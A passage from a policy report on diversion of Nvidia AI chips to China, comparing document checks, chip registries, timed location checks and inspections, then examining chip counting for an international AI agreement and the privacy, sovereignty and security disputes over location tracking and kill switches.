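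Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* quotes Nvidia as saying that diversion amounts to "less than one half of one percent in recent court cases". As worded, that figure covers only court cases, so it excludes any diversion that prosecutors have not found.

### Routes in the documented cases

Operation Gatekeeper, a federal investigation in Texas, concerned chips that smugglers obtained inside the United States. Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company pleaded guilty in October 2025. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. More than $50 million came by wire from China.

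Prosecutors allege that others in the network used straw buyers, who posed as the real customers, and claimed the chips were for American companies or countries that needed no licence. Workers in American warehouses allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fake company called "SANDKYAN", and the export papers described generic computer parts.

BIS agents detained one of Hsu's shipments in Atlanta in February 2025. The Wire China reports that he then switched to a network of warehouses around New York. The authorities eventually seized more than $50 million worth of GPUs. The June 2026 version of the Chip Security Act would not have helped much at the start of this scheme, because it does not apply to chips inside the United States.

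C4ADS found its cases without any access to the chips. It used Southeast Asian trade data to identify the 50 shipments that went to Hong Kong and China, and Chinese government records to find 56 restricted chips that universities and research institutes bought between July 2025 and January 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* reports that some valuable consignments in the trade data were declared oddly, with round-number values and no recorded weight, freight or insurance. Some chips went from Taiwan to Vietnam, where testing plants are a plausible reason to send them.

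Profit New Limited, a Hong Kong importer, traded $8.7 million of chips on a single day in March 2025, shortly before the United States tightened its controls. If all of those chips were in the 50 shipments, that day accounted for about two-thirds of their total value, and most of the other shipments must have been very small.

Megaspeed, the Singapore data-centre company, is accused of diverting chips on a much larger scale. The Commerce Department began its inquiry in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity while monitoring for diversion, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records, and in June Nvidia put the company on an internal "no-sell" list. Huang told senators that Megaspeed had blocked some inspections, and that Nvidia had found no proof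 of smuggling but was still investigating. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

The main public evidence is a mismatch between two counts. Epoch quotes press reports that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs from 2023 to November 2025, while Nvidia found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at its sites. The missing chips, roughly 50,000, could be in China, in a warehouse or on their way to a data centre, and Epoch's model allows for any number of diverted chips from zero to 50,000.

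Smugglers may also remove chips from a data centre that has already passed inspection. In December 2025 The Information reported that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had developed a new model with thousands of chips that had been in use abroad until someone dismantled the equipment and brought it to China. Nvidia called such claims "far-fetched" and said it had seen no evidence, according to HeadTopics' *Nvidia AI Chips Still Reach China Despite US Export Controls*, which summarises an AFP report. DeepSeek did not comment.

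Chance has also led to detection. Taiwanese authorities were investigating drug smuggling when they found an alleged scheme to export 130 servers with B300 chips, 74 of which reached China. The paperwork listed Japan as the destination.

### Which check would have raised an alarm

The table assumes that the registry requires each chip to be installed and to respond to a first location check by a fixed date after the sale.

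| Route | Earliest known evidence | Document check | Registry | Delay check | Inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw buyers in the US (Gatekeeper) | BIS agents stopped a shipment | At the sale, if the seller asked where the servers would run | At the installation deadline, if it covered domestic sales | At the first missed reply, if it covered domestic sales | At the airport or the relabelling warehouse |
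| Shipment through a third country (C4ADS) | Trade data, after the event | At re-export, from blank or rounded entries | At the installation deadline | At the first missed reply | Only during a short stay in a warehouse |
| Cloud company as importer (Megaspeed) | Commerce Department monitoring | Before the first sale, from unclear ownership | When installed chips fell behind imports | At the first missed reply | At the first count against the import list |
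| Removal after installation (DeepSeek report) | Press report | Probably never | Only if the holder reported the move | At the next check | At the next visit |

Document checks can detect smuggling earliest, before the chips leave the seller. Prosecutors alleged in March 2026 that three men had ordered 750 servers for $170 million in October 2023 and had claimed that the buyers were in Thailand. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the purchase failed because of one company's compliance controls. A second order, for 500 servers, also failed. Tracking could not have improved on either outcome, because no chips left the seller.

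A seller can also check whether the buyer has enough data-centre capacity for the servers it orders. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* identifies the customer in the Super Micro case as OBON, a Bangkok company, and quotes officials who think Nvidia should have noticed that OBON lacked the roughly 100 MW of data-centre space its servers required. That figure is reasonable, since the 80,000 chips Epoch estimates were involved would need about 120 MW at 1.5 kW each.

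Nvidia answered that a startup's growth plan is "not a 'red flag'", and that owning servers helps young companies raise money for buildings. This is reasonable when a company places its order, but much less so a year later if the servers have arrived and there is still no building. An installation deadline would let a startup make its case when it orders, and would still expose a buyer whose data centre never appeared.

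Most of these alarms would come from missed deadlines, so the chips might already be in China. But the alarms would come within months and would not depend on the judgement of someone with a reason to ignore them. GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have* reports that Nvidia and Super Micro often leave inspections to local sales staff, and that prosecutors have accused some inspectors of conspiring with smugglers.

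In the Megaspeed case, a list of the imported chips would have been nearly enough by itself to detect smuggling. If 50,000 of the 136,000 chips were missing, an inspector who asked to see ten chosen at random from the list would have had a 99% chance of finding at least one missing. Megaspeed would then have had to explain where it was.

A registry would also make chance sightings more useful. The Israeli security firm Lava identified 32 B300s in the network of China Telecom, a state-owned company, through an Nvidia monitoring program that operators can leave open to outsiders. Lava could not tell where the chips were. If investigators could read the chips' serial numbers, the registry would show the last company that reported holding them. The same applies to any serial number in a university's purchase records.

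### Choosing which sites to visit

Tracking would help BIS most in deciding where to send its few inspectors. Suppose 100 sites received exported chips and two diverted theirs. A remote check catches 90% of the diverting sites and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones.

| | Sites | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverted | 2 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Honest | 98 | 4.9 | 93.1 |
| Total | 100 | 6.7 | 93.3 |

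The check produces about seven alarms, of which about two are real. Inspectors visit seven sites instead of 100, and each visit has a 27% chance of finding a diversion, compared with 2% for a visit to a site picked at random.

The remote check has a 19% chance of missing at least one of the two diverting sites. But a site that passes is about a tenth as likely to have diverted its chips as it was before the check, which justifies visiting it rarely. Some visits are still needed, because a smuggler who had learned to deceive the remote check would otherwise never be caught.

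False alarms outnumber real ones when diversion is rare, as in the hypothetical registry of a million chips. If only two sites in 1,000 had diverted their chips, the same check would raise about 52 alarms, and fewer than two would be real. If ten sites in 100 had, two-thirds of the alarms would be real. Remote checks would save the most work among little-known importers in countries that smugglers already use. Checks on the data centres of large American cloud companies would mostly produce false alarms, which is one argument for letting those companies certify their own chips.

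BIS should also weigh each alarm by the number of chips involved. An unexplained gap at a company that has imported 136,000 GPUs deserves a visit before an eight-chip university server that isn't reporting, even if the university is more likely to be cheating.

### What tracking misses

If a smuggler diverts a server from an airport warehouse before anyone installs it, the registry will show it as "in transit" until the deadline passes.

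OODA Loop's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* summarises a report that American authorities have secretly put location trackers in selected shipments of advanced chips. The report cites two people with direct knowledge. Five people in the server trade also said they knew of trackers in shipments from manufacturers such as Dell and Super Micro. The authorities use trackers only on shipments already under investigation, as they have done for decades with goods such as aircraft parts, and the evidence can help build a prosecution.

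A tracker can follow a crate while the chips inside are switched off, which a delay check cannot do. But trackers help only when someone already suspects the shipment. They are also easier to defeat now that people in the trade know about them. In both the Gatekeeper and Super Micro cases, smugglers allegedly opened or repacked the goods before sending them on, which would have given them a chance to find a tracker.

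If a data centre in China keeps its smuggled chips offline, tracking would show that they were missing and who last held them, but not where they had gone. That is enough for most enforcement purposes, because BIS can act against the last holder but could not enter the data centre even if it knew the location.

Tracking does nothing about Chinese companies that rent chips placed lawfully abroad, because every check would confirm that the chips were in the right place. Customers without a good internet connection to the chips can carry their data there in person. In March 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report described by Fortune (2025), Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to build AI models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home.

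Epoch's April 2026 smuggling estimate excludes this computing power, much of which Chinese companies could then use legally. BIS's November rule now restricts the largest cases. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would go further, but SemiAnalysis reports that Nvidia and Oracle have opposed it. SemiAnalysis prefers to let Chinese developers rent from trusted providers abroad, because the United States can monitor rented chips and cut off access to them but has no control over smuggled ones.

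### Would tracking justify more exports?

Like Huizenga, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group, hopes that tracking would allow more exports. Its *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* argues that BIS faces a bad choice between restricting exports broadly, which reduces smuggling but drives buyers towards Chinese chips, and approving more exports, which means accepting more diversion. With location checks, BIS could approve a sale and find out whether the chips stayed where they were sent.

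The argument has become more practical since BIS's November rule extended licensing to five more countries. GZERO Media reports that Nvidia also told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, four of the five. An honest Malaysian cloud company now suffers for the conduct of others and has few ways to prove that it is different. Regular location checks would help it do so. CNAS suggested in 2025 that BIS could use licences to require foreign owners to prove periodically that their chips were not in China.

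BIS could also limit how many chips a smuggler can divert by releasing them in stages. If it licensed 10,000 chips in five lots of 2,000, and released each lot only after location checks had confirmed that the previous one was at the declared site, a front company that diverted everything would get only 2,000 chips. A more patient smuggler could install all five lots, pass every check and then dismantle the data centre. The checks would expose the removal quickly, but the chips would be gone, so BIS would still need to examine the buyer before approving the first lot.

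Some supporters of location checks do not want looser export controls in return. Dorsey, for example, treats the checks as an extra layer of accountability that does not reduce the need for strong controls.

Critics doubt that location data would give BIS the information it needs. Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, argues that a chip's location does not show who is using it, and that the costs and false alarms would fall on law-abiding firms while experienced smugglers kept operating. He would prefer better vetting of customers, tighter oversight of resellers and more monitoring of cloud services.

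Some of his objections are weaker than they were in May 2025. He was writing about the first version of the bill, before it offered audits as an alternative. His point that a proxy network can disguise a chip's location does not hold for a delay check, because a proxy can only slow the reply. Honest firms would still face a burden, but the triage example suggests a handful of visits for every 100 sites if the false-alarm rate stayed near 5%.

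His point about users is much harder to answer, and it counts most against the case for more exports. If BIS approved more sales to Malaysia because it could confirm that the chips stayed there, Chinese companies would have more chips to rent in Malaysia. That would be acceptable if the controls are meant only to keep the hardware out of China, where no one can inspect it or switch off access. If the controls are meant to limit the computing power available to Chinese AI developers anywhere, a licence for a doubtful destination would also have to require the data centre to check its customers and let someone audit those checks.

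## Counting chips for an international AI agreement

Export controls can still work when some chips are smuggled, but a single hidden cluster could break an agreement between states to limit large-scale AI development. Honest reports on every other cluster would not reveal the breach.

### Why a limit needs a total

Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting. Data centres log what their chips do, inspectors verify the logs, and the state then shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a forbidden training run.

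Suppose a state declares 1 million H100s, which could run for 2.16 billion chip-hours over 90 days. If inspectors verify 2.05 billion of those, the unverified 110 million equal about 51,000 chips running the whole time. If the state actually owns 1.1 million chips, the verified logs would look the same, but the unverified remainder would be 326 million chip-hours, or about 151,000 chips.

The most detailed study of how to check compliance with such an agreement is *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation RAND. They prefer counting chips to counting electricity, which has many other uses, or algorithms and data, which take up almost no space. Counting AI chips would also leave most of the electronics industry unaffected. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than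 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023.

### Correct and complete

A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out. Baker and colleagues use this distinction to divide verification of an AI agreement into four tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that declared chips did the work their owners reported, that this work obeyed the rules, that the same chips did no other large-scale work, and that no large group of chips is missing from the declaration.

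A state that wants to cheat will use the method inspectors are least likely to detect. If inspectors would catch 95% of false reports from declared sites but only 30% of undeclared clusters, the state will build an undeclared cluster and have a 30% chance of being caught. Better inspections of declared sites would not raise that chance.

A state could also exceed the limit by combining smaller violations. If the limit is 10,000 chips, it could misuse 6,000 at declared sites and hide another 6,000 elsewhere. Baker and colleagues suggest a buffer, such as setting the threshold for each kind of violation at half the overall limit.

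Randomly sampling chips from a state's declaration is a good way to check whether its entries are correct, but it can't reveal chips the state left out. To check that the declaration is complete, inspectors need a list that the state did not write, such as the chipmaker's production records. They could draw serial numbers from that list and ask each state to present the chips or explain what happened to them.

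### Building the inventory

On an agreed date, each state would declare its chips, their owners and their sites. Scher and Thiergart rate such a registry as highly feasible in less than a year. They would borrow the definition of an AI chip from US export rules, which consider a chip's performance and whether its maker sells it for data centres.

Baker and colleagues suggest that small users might be exempt. That would spare universities, but an exemption for anyone with fewer than 500 chips would let about 200 front companies hold 100,000 chips between them. States may also hesitate to reveal sites that an enemy could attack. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted the same risk when they told each other where their nuclear bases were.

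Inspectors would then compare the declaration with production and trade records:

undeclared chips = chips made at home + imports − exports − chips scrapped − chips declared

A state supplies many of these figures itself, so the result is only as reliable as the outside records used to check them. Nvidia and TSMC hold the best manufacturing records for Nvidia's chips. TSMC is based in Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory, so even deciding who should hand over the records could be a diplomatic problem.

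China's chip imports are especially uncertain because of smuggling. The top of Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips is more than five times the bottom. Chinese owners would have to declare chips supplied in breach of American law, and they are unlikely to do so unless the United States promises not to use the declarations against them or their suppliers.

After the first count, inspectors need a way to recognise each chip again. Recent Nvidia chips can sign a challenge to prove their identity, but older ones would need a tag, or a seal on the server. If 20 million chips sat in eight-chip servers, inspectors would have to seal 2.5 million servers. If each inspector sealed 100 servers a day, 100 inspectors would need 250 working days. Scher and Thiergart would add cameras and perimeter controls, and suggest moving chips into fewer data centres. Companies could still own the chips and use them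 remotely.

New chips should be easier to follow. Scher and Thiergart say that fewer than 20 facilities make the most advanced ones, so inspectors could begin the custody record at the factory. They also propose tracking the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and expect that this could prevent secret production for years. This may be too optimistic for China, whose largest foundry, SMIC, has made advanced chips with older machines that inspectors would also need to track.

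Some discrepancies will remain. Baker and colleagues list responses of increasing severity. The verifier could ask for clarification, investigate a particular site, apply more intrusive checks there, demand a temporary shutdown of the cluster, or impose a partial penalty. They also suggest treating a host government's failure to report a company's violation as evidence that the government is behind it, because the government should normally notice before foreign inspectors do.

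### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues identify six verification layers, each defined as a set of similar methods that could carry out all four checking tasks without the other layers.

| Layer | How it would deal with hidden chips | Readiness, in their view |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Tamper-proof chips refuse forbidden work wherever they are | Unsolved technical problems; insecure chips may need replacing |
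| Network taps, which sample the data that chips exchange | Tamper-proof servers refuse forbidden work | Strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chip |
| Physical sensors, such as power meters | Inspectors follow samples of chips from factory to destruction | Unsolved technical problems; sensors still to make and install |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report a hidden cluster | Ready to implement, but effectiveness unclear |
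| Interviews with staff | Answers contradict the declaration | Simple, with precedents; depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, interception and hacking | Long established; may not need the other state's cooperation |

The first three of the six layers do less to ensure completeness than the total suggests. Taps and sensors monitor only the machines they are attached to, so the table pairs each with another method for finding hidden chips. Locked chips and servers would make a secret cluster useless, but only after someone had found the factories and older clusters and installed the locks. Baker and colleagues concede that locking chips is therefore only partly independent of the other layers. In practice, completeness depends on tracking chips from the factory and on people who might disclose hidden ones.

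A large AI project involves many people. The papers that introduced GPT-4, Llama 3 and Gemini name 287, 529 and 1,254 contributors, and the GPT-4 figure excludes Microsoft's staff. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors regularly meet employees in person, so that a government could not easily silence the employees. They warn that fewer people could be involved as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

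A working paper that drew on 18 expert interviews concludes that the methods based on people could give some assurance soon, but that states will probably be able to circumvent the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. The paper outlines a plausible answer to every method of evasion it identifies, but most of those answers are untested.

### Chips, keys and landmarks between rivals

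When BIS checks an exported H100, it can rely on Nvidia, an American company, for the chip's design, key and certificate. A Chinese inspector in an American data centre could not rely on Nvidia in the same way, because the US government might persuade it to falsify its records or certificates. American inspectors would have the same doubts about Huawei, and no American company's sales records cover its Ascend chips. The Commerce Department's and Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 differ by 600,000 chips, equivalent to about 320,000 H100s at the average performance in Epoch's figures.

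Inspectors could check a rival's chips by taking a random sample, stripping away each chip's layers one at a time, scanning them with an electron microscope and comparing the result with the declared design. Baker and colleagues think this could expose deliberate backdoors, though it would destroy the sampled chips and might reveal trade secrets. The designer would also have to give up its usual power to approve firmware, since it could otherwise replace trustworthy firmware with an untrustworthy version later.

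If inspectors found that the chips were insecure, the chips might have to be replaced, because hardware flaws usually cannot be repaired after manufacture. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Landmark servers are less of a problem than keys, because each state could trust a fast reply to a landmark that it controlled, perhaps in its own embassy. But verifying a treaty requires more precise locations than enforcing an export licence. BIS mostly wants to know that a chip is outside China, whereas a treaty partner wants to know that it is in the declared building and not in a secret one 50 km away. A reply to an embassy in Beijing could seldom show which building the chip was in.

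### Devices fitted outside the chip

Rivals could avoid relying on each other's chips by attaching a separate device that both had examined. Baker and colleagues recommend that all parties use one published design, kept as simple as possible. The host state would scan the devices for hidden functions, take some apart and watch them being made. It would also limit what they could transmit, so that they could not be used for spying. The inspecting state would put each device in an enclosure that shows tampering, and open a random sample from time to time.

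The simplest version for counting chips would be the second processor that Scher and Thiergart suggest fitting beside each AI chip to answer location checks. They estimate that it would take one to two years to develop, and about another year to produce in quantity and fit to existing chips. A new AI chip with better security would take at least two years, and more than a year after that to make up most of the stock. The add-on takes less time because its processor can be slow and simple. But installing it requires physical access to every chip, so it can't help with chips that nobody has found.

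Taps that record what chips are doing would be harder to build. A link between chips can carry about 1 terabyte a second, enough to fill an ordinary hard drive, so a tap would have to sample the data or process it immediately. One tap per chip would mean millions of taps. One per rack would cost less but leave a larger margin of error.

This work has received little funding. Baker and colleagues count $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one family of these devices, with another $2 million to $10 million expected for related research.

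### What a 5% error could hide

If the world had 20 million H100-equivalent chips and inspectors could account for them to within 5%, up to 1 million could be missing without contradicting the inventory. O'Gara and colleagues wrote in 2025 that frontier developers typically used more than 100,000 H100s to train a model, so the missing chips could make up as many as ten clusters of that size.

Another measure is the time needed for a large training run. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a well-run training job might achieve a third of that.

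| Uncertainty in the inventory | Chips that could be hidden | Days to reach 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,000,000 | 3.5 |
| 1% | 200,000 | 17 |
| 0.5% | 100,000 | 35 |
| 0.1% | 20,000 | 174 |
| 0.05% | 10,000 | 347 |

A 5% error, or about a million H100s, could therefore hide many times the chips a forbidden project needs. Running them all would draw about 1.5 GW, far more than the largest data centre Epoch AI had ranked by September 2026, but 100,000 would be enough for such a project. At $25,000 each, those would cost $2.5 billion. Scher and Thiergart assume that states might spend billions on AI projects and perhaps billions more on evading verification.

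The margin is only the number of chips that could be in secret use because the inventory cannot account for them. Many of these chips would be broken, in storage or recorded under the wrong owner, and anyone cheating would still have to power, cool and staff a secret site.

A single worldwide percentage also obscures how much the two main parties' stocks differ. By Epoch's count, Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's AI computing power, or about 1 million H100-equivalents excluding smuggled chips, so a 5% error in the world total is about as large as China's whole recorded stock. Five American companies own about 14 million. A 5% error in each declaration could hide 50,000 chips in China's and about 710,000 in the American companies'. To limit both to 50,000, inspectors would need to count the American chips to within about 0.35%. Negotiators would do better to agree on a maximum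 number of unexplained chips than on a percentage.

Larger samples would help only up to a point. To have a 95% chance of including at least one chip from a hidden stock of 0.05%, inspectors would need to trace about 6,000 chips from the makers' records, which is manageable. But if honest owners had lost track of 1% of their chips through scrapping, bankruptcy or bad paperwork, the sample would include about 60 chips missing for innocent reasons and three that had been hidden. Inspectors would have to resolve nearly all of these cases to find the three hidden chips. The treaty's accuracy would therefore depend more on the quality of ordinary custody records than on the number of inspectors.

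Because chips and algorithms keep improving, Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could keep AI below a fixed level of capability indefinitely. They see verification as a way to gain time to prepare defences before dangerous capabilities spread.

### What governments have proposed

The inventories described above are researchers' proposals. Official talks between the United States and China have started with something much smaller. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), published by ChinaTechNews, quotes both announcements. The quoted passages are nearly identical, but the White House writes "Super Intelligence" where Beijing writes "AI". Neither mentions chips or verification.

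The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, gave more detail on 10 November, before a further meeting in Shenzhen. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control of them. Governments can share such methods without counting chips. The newspaper also reports that in September Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

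Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect a system for reporting incidents, not comprehensive governance of AI. One of them, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, said the September results might already be close to the most that current relations allow.

The incident channel could still help the two governments prepare for a chip inventory. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree which ones to pass on. Similarly, before declaring chips, each government would need to require companies to report holdings above an agreed minimum size. Even the Chip Security Act, in its June text, would not create such a duty for chips inside the United States, which Chinese inspectors would most want to count.

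## Privacy, sovereignty and abuse

A record of where AI chips are would be useful to many people besides inspectors. A cloud company could use it to learn how much capacity a competitor has, and an enemy could use it to choose targets. Buyers outside the United States also worry that a chip able to report its location might let Washington switch it off. In 2025, China's internet regulator raised concerns about both location tracking and remote shutdown in Nvidia's H20.

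### What the records reveal

A delay check needs only a chip's identity and one quick reply. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, the most widely used monitoring system, collects far more. The notes to its agent program list each GPU's power draw, temperature, clock speed and memory use, the server's disk and network activity, and the software containers on the machine (NVIDIA, 2026).

| Data | What a reader could infer | Does a check that chips are outside China need it? |
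|---|---|---|
| Serial numbers or keys | Fleet size and chip models | Yes |
| Site | Which building to visit, or to attack | Only the country |
| Dates of replies and gaps | Uptime, outages, repairs | Only the latest reply |
| Changes of owner | Sales, expiring leases, financial trouble | No, though the rule on Chinese parent companies does |
| Power and utilisation | When a large training run starts and ends | No |

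Nvidia is an awkward recipient for some of this data because it runs its own cloud service, which it says has hundreds of thousands of GPUs. A neocloud in Johor must now tell Nvidia how busy its machines are. The requirement's stated purpose is to confirm the chips' identity and location for American audits, and neither needs utilisation data. Nvidia could offer an inventory-only version that would satisfy the same audits.

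Customers may also have less control over their reported location than when they typed in a zone themselves. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system now uses server data and communication delays to judge whether chips are at authorised sites.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund answers privacy worries about the Chip Security Act by saying that companies would keep location data to themselves unless they had a diversion to report. The system could work that way, but every published version of the bill would also let the Commerce Department keep its own record of each chip's location and end user. Kellerman adds in *This Chip will Self-Destruct* that the government could subpoena the companies' data even if it kept no database.

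The June 2026 amendment extends the confidentiality rule in existing export law to this information. That rule keeps the information from the public unless the Commerce Secretary decides that releasing it is in the national interest. The amendment sets no limit on how long Commerce may keep the record.

Hoefer warns that location tracking could reveal where sensitive sites are. It would reveal little new about the largest data centres, whose locations are already known from satellite images, permits and press releases. The risk is greater for a bank, a hospital or a defence ministry with a few hundred chips in an ordinary building. Someone who stole the registry would have the locations and owners of all such sites.

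### A country or an address

Suppose a landmark server in Singapore confirms that a chip is outside China because its reply arrived in less than 19.7 ms. If the server records only that the chip passed, the registry has no more precise location for it. If the server also records the response time, a reply after 0.3 ms would show that the chip was within 30 km of the server.

Two sources report location checks that are too imprecise to identify a chip's address. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund describes timed checks as accurate to about 50 miles, and a circle of that radius covers some 20,000 km², more than 25 times the area of Singapore. Kellerman describes a start-up's demonstration that used Google's data centres as landmarks and placed an H100 within 500 km.

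Other entries in the file can still reveal a data centre's address. If a company has only one data centre in Malaysia, its name and the word "Malaysia" are enough to identify the site. Fleet Intelligence also sends Nvidia the server's public internet address. Coarse timing therefore protects owners with several sites or an unpublicised one, provided the rest of the file is equally coarse.

Physical audits reveal more than timed remote checks, because the auditor needs the exact address, a map of the racks and the names of staff. A ministry that keeps its chips offline for security cannot answer a remote challenge, so it might have to accept an audit and disclose more than a commercial cloud company would. Nvidia plans to inspect customers' sites after delivery, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

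### Reporting and disabling

A location report only sends information out of a chip. Disabling a chip requires either sending it a command or designing it to stop when it no longer receives permission to run. Researchers have proposed the second method as "offline licensing", in which the owner has to renew the chip's licence periodically. It would work even on a chip with no internet connection. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have instead proposed a form of region locking.

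A government can require location reports without requiring either of these. But location reporting is not completely separate from them, because Nvidia approves the firmware its chips run and could add a restriction in a later update. The owner would still have to install that update. Owners can protect themselves by refusing updates, but they would then miss fixes for security flaws.

### The H20 dispute

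Washington blocked sales of the H20, Nvidia's weakened chip for China, in April 2025 and promised in July to let them resume. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain the chip's "backdoor security risks" and submit supporting documents. A back door is a hidden way to bypass a system's normal protections.

The regulator gave two reasons: American lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, and unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies were mature. English translations of the second reason differ. TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025) says the chips "have" these technologies. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) says the technologies are "already mature", which could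 be true even if Nvidia had not put them in the H20.

One likely source is Representative Bill Foster, who helped launch the tracking bill. According to Điện tử Ứng dụng's *Chip AI H20 của Nvidia bị giám sát gắt gao*, a Vietnamese report, he had said that many existing chips, including Nvidia's, already contained location-verification technology.

Nvidia denied the accusation and in August published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, aimed as much at Washington as at Beijing. It called built-in shut-off controls "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and compared them to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. It accepted optional software that the user controls.

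Yuyuan Tantian, a social-media account linked to China's state broadcaster, claimed that hardware back doors could shut down Nvidia's H20 remotely and advised consumers to avoid the chip, according to Điện tử Ứng dụng's *Nvidia phản bác cáo buộc bảo mật từ Trung Quốc*. On 12 August, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that officials had sent companies notices discouraging use of the H20, most strongly for government and security work. The notices were not an outright ban, according to the longer copy of the story in Advisor Perspectives (2025). On 22 August, Huang said that China had asked about back doors and that Nvidia had made it very clear the H20 had none (德正 (2025), for Deutsche Welle).

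Neither the regulator nor Yuyuan Tantian published test results, recordings of network traffic or code. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said he was "skeptical" because the announcement gave so little detail, according to a reader's comment on *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025).

The tracking claim about Nvidia's H20 chip had some basis, because the H20 belongs to the same Hopper generation as the H100, on which engineers have built a prototype location check. But the check needs extra software and a network connection, and nobody showed that the H20 was running such a check. No comparable demonstration supported the remote-shutdown claim. Nvidia's denial is also hard for outsiders to confirm, because much of its firmware is secret.

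China's later decisions suggest that security was only part of the motive. In August 2025 officials were also asking companies to justify buying H20s instead of Chinese chips, according to a Financial Times report cited by Tom's Hardware. Trump allowed sales of the more powerful H200 that December, but Beijing withheld its permission for months. In May 2026 Chinese customs reportedly banned the RTX 5090D V2, a gaming card that the American tracking proposals would probably not cover.

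Beijing later relented on the H200, and the first shipments arrived more than eight months after Trump's decision, according to *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* (Tom's Hardware). By November Nvidia was selling only small amounts in China (The Business Times, *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms*, 2026), and that month it told investors it had stopped selling licensed H200s (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*).

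The dispute could easily return. The June amendment covers chips exported to any foreign country, so an H200 sold lawfully to a Beijing company would need a security mechanism. China's Data Security Law, which the regulator cited in 2025, bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign law-enforcement bodies without approval. A chip owner in China might be unable to satisfy both governments.

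### A new point of attack

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, a Washington policy group, argues that mandatory location verification would make chips less secure everywhere. American and allied customers buy the same chips, so an attacker who broke the mechanism might learn where sensitive government, military or infrastructure systems are, or use it to break into those systems and disrupt them. Older chips could still have the flaw after it was fixed in newer ones.

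Supporters respond that a timed check carries no customer data, because neither the random value nor the signed reply reveals what the chip is computing.

This addresses the privacy objection better than the security one. Any program that accepts outside messages can contain a bug that an attacker could exploit. Under the protocol that IAPS describes, owners also let landmarks' traffic through their firewalls. It would be safer for the server to open each connection itself and accept only a fixed-length value. That would not reduce accuracy, because the landmark could still time its challenge over the open connection. The remaining risk is that a flaw in one widely installed program would affect every machine that runs it.

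Both Nvidia and the Center compare the idea to the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 with a built-in way for the government to read messages. Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, then showed that users could defeat the government's access while still using the encryption. The Center wrongly describes his finding as a flaw that allowed unauthorised access through this back door. His result is better evidence that owners will find ways around a mandatory location check than that outsiders will break in through one. The comparison is also loose because the Clipper chip exposed the content of messages, while a timed check has no access to content.

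The Center was writing about the May 2025 bill, which lacked the later clause on kill switches and geofencing. According to the FDD Action (2026) summary of the March 2026 committee text, that clause ensures that the required mechanisms do not affect how chips function. Huizenga's June amendment, the newest published text, applies the clause to any mechanism that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip or would "meaningfully undermine" its cybersecurity.

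The act's clause on kill switches limits only what the act requires, so a chipmaker could still add one voluntarily. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund therefore overstates the clause's effect when it says the act "explicitly forbids" kill switches. The word "meaningfully" in the clause also leaves Commerce to judge how much added risk is acceptable.

### Hosts that answer to Washington

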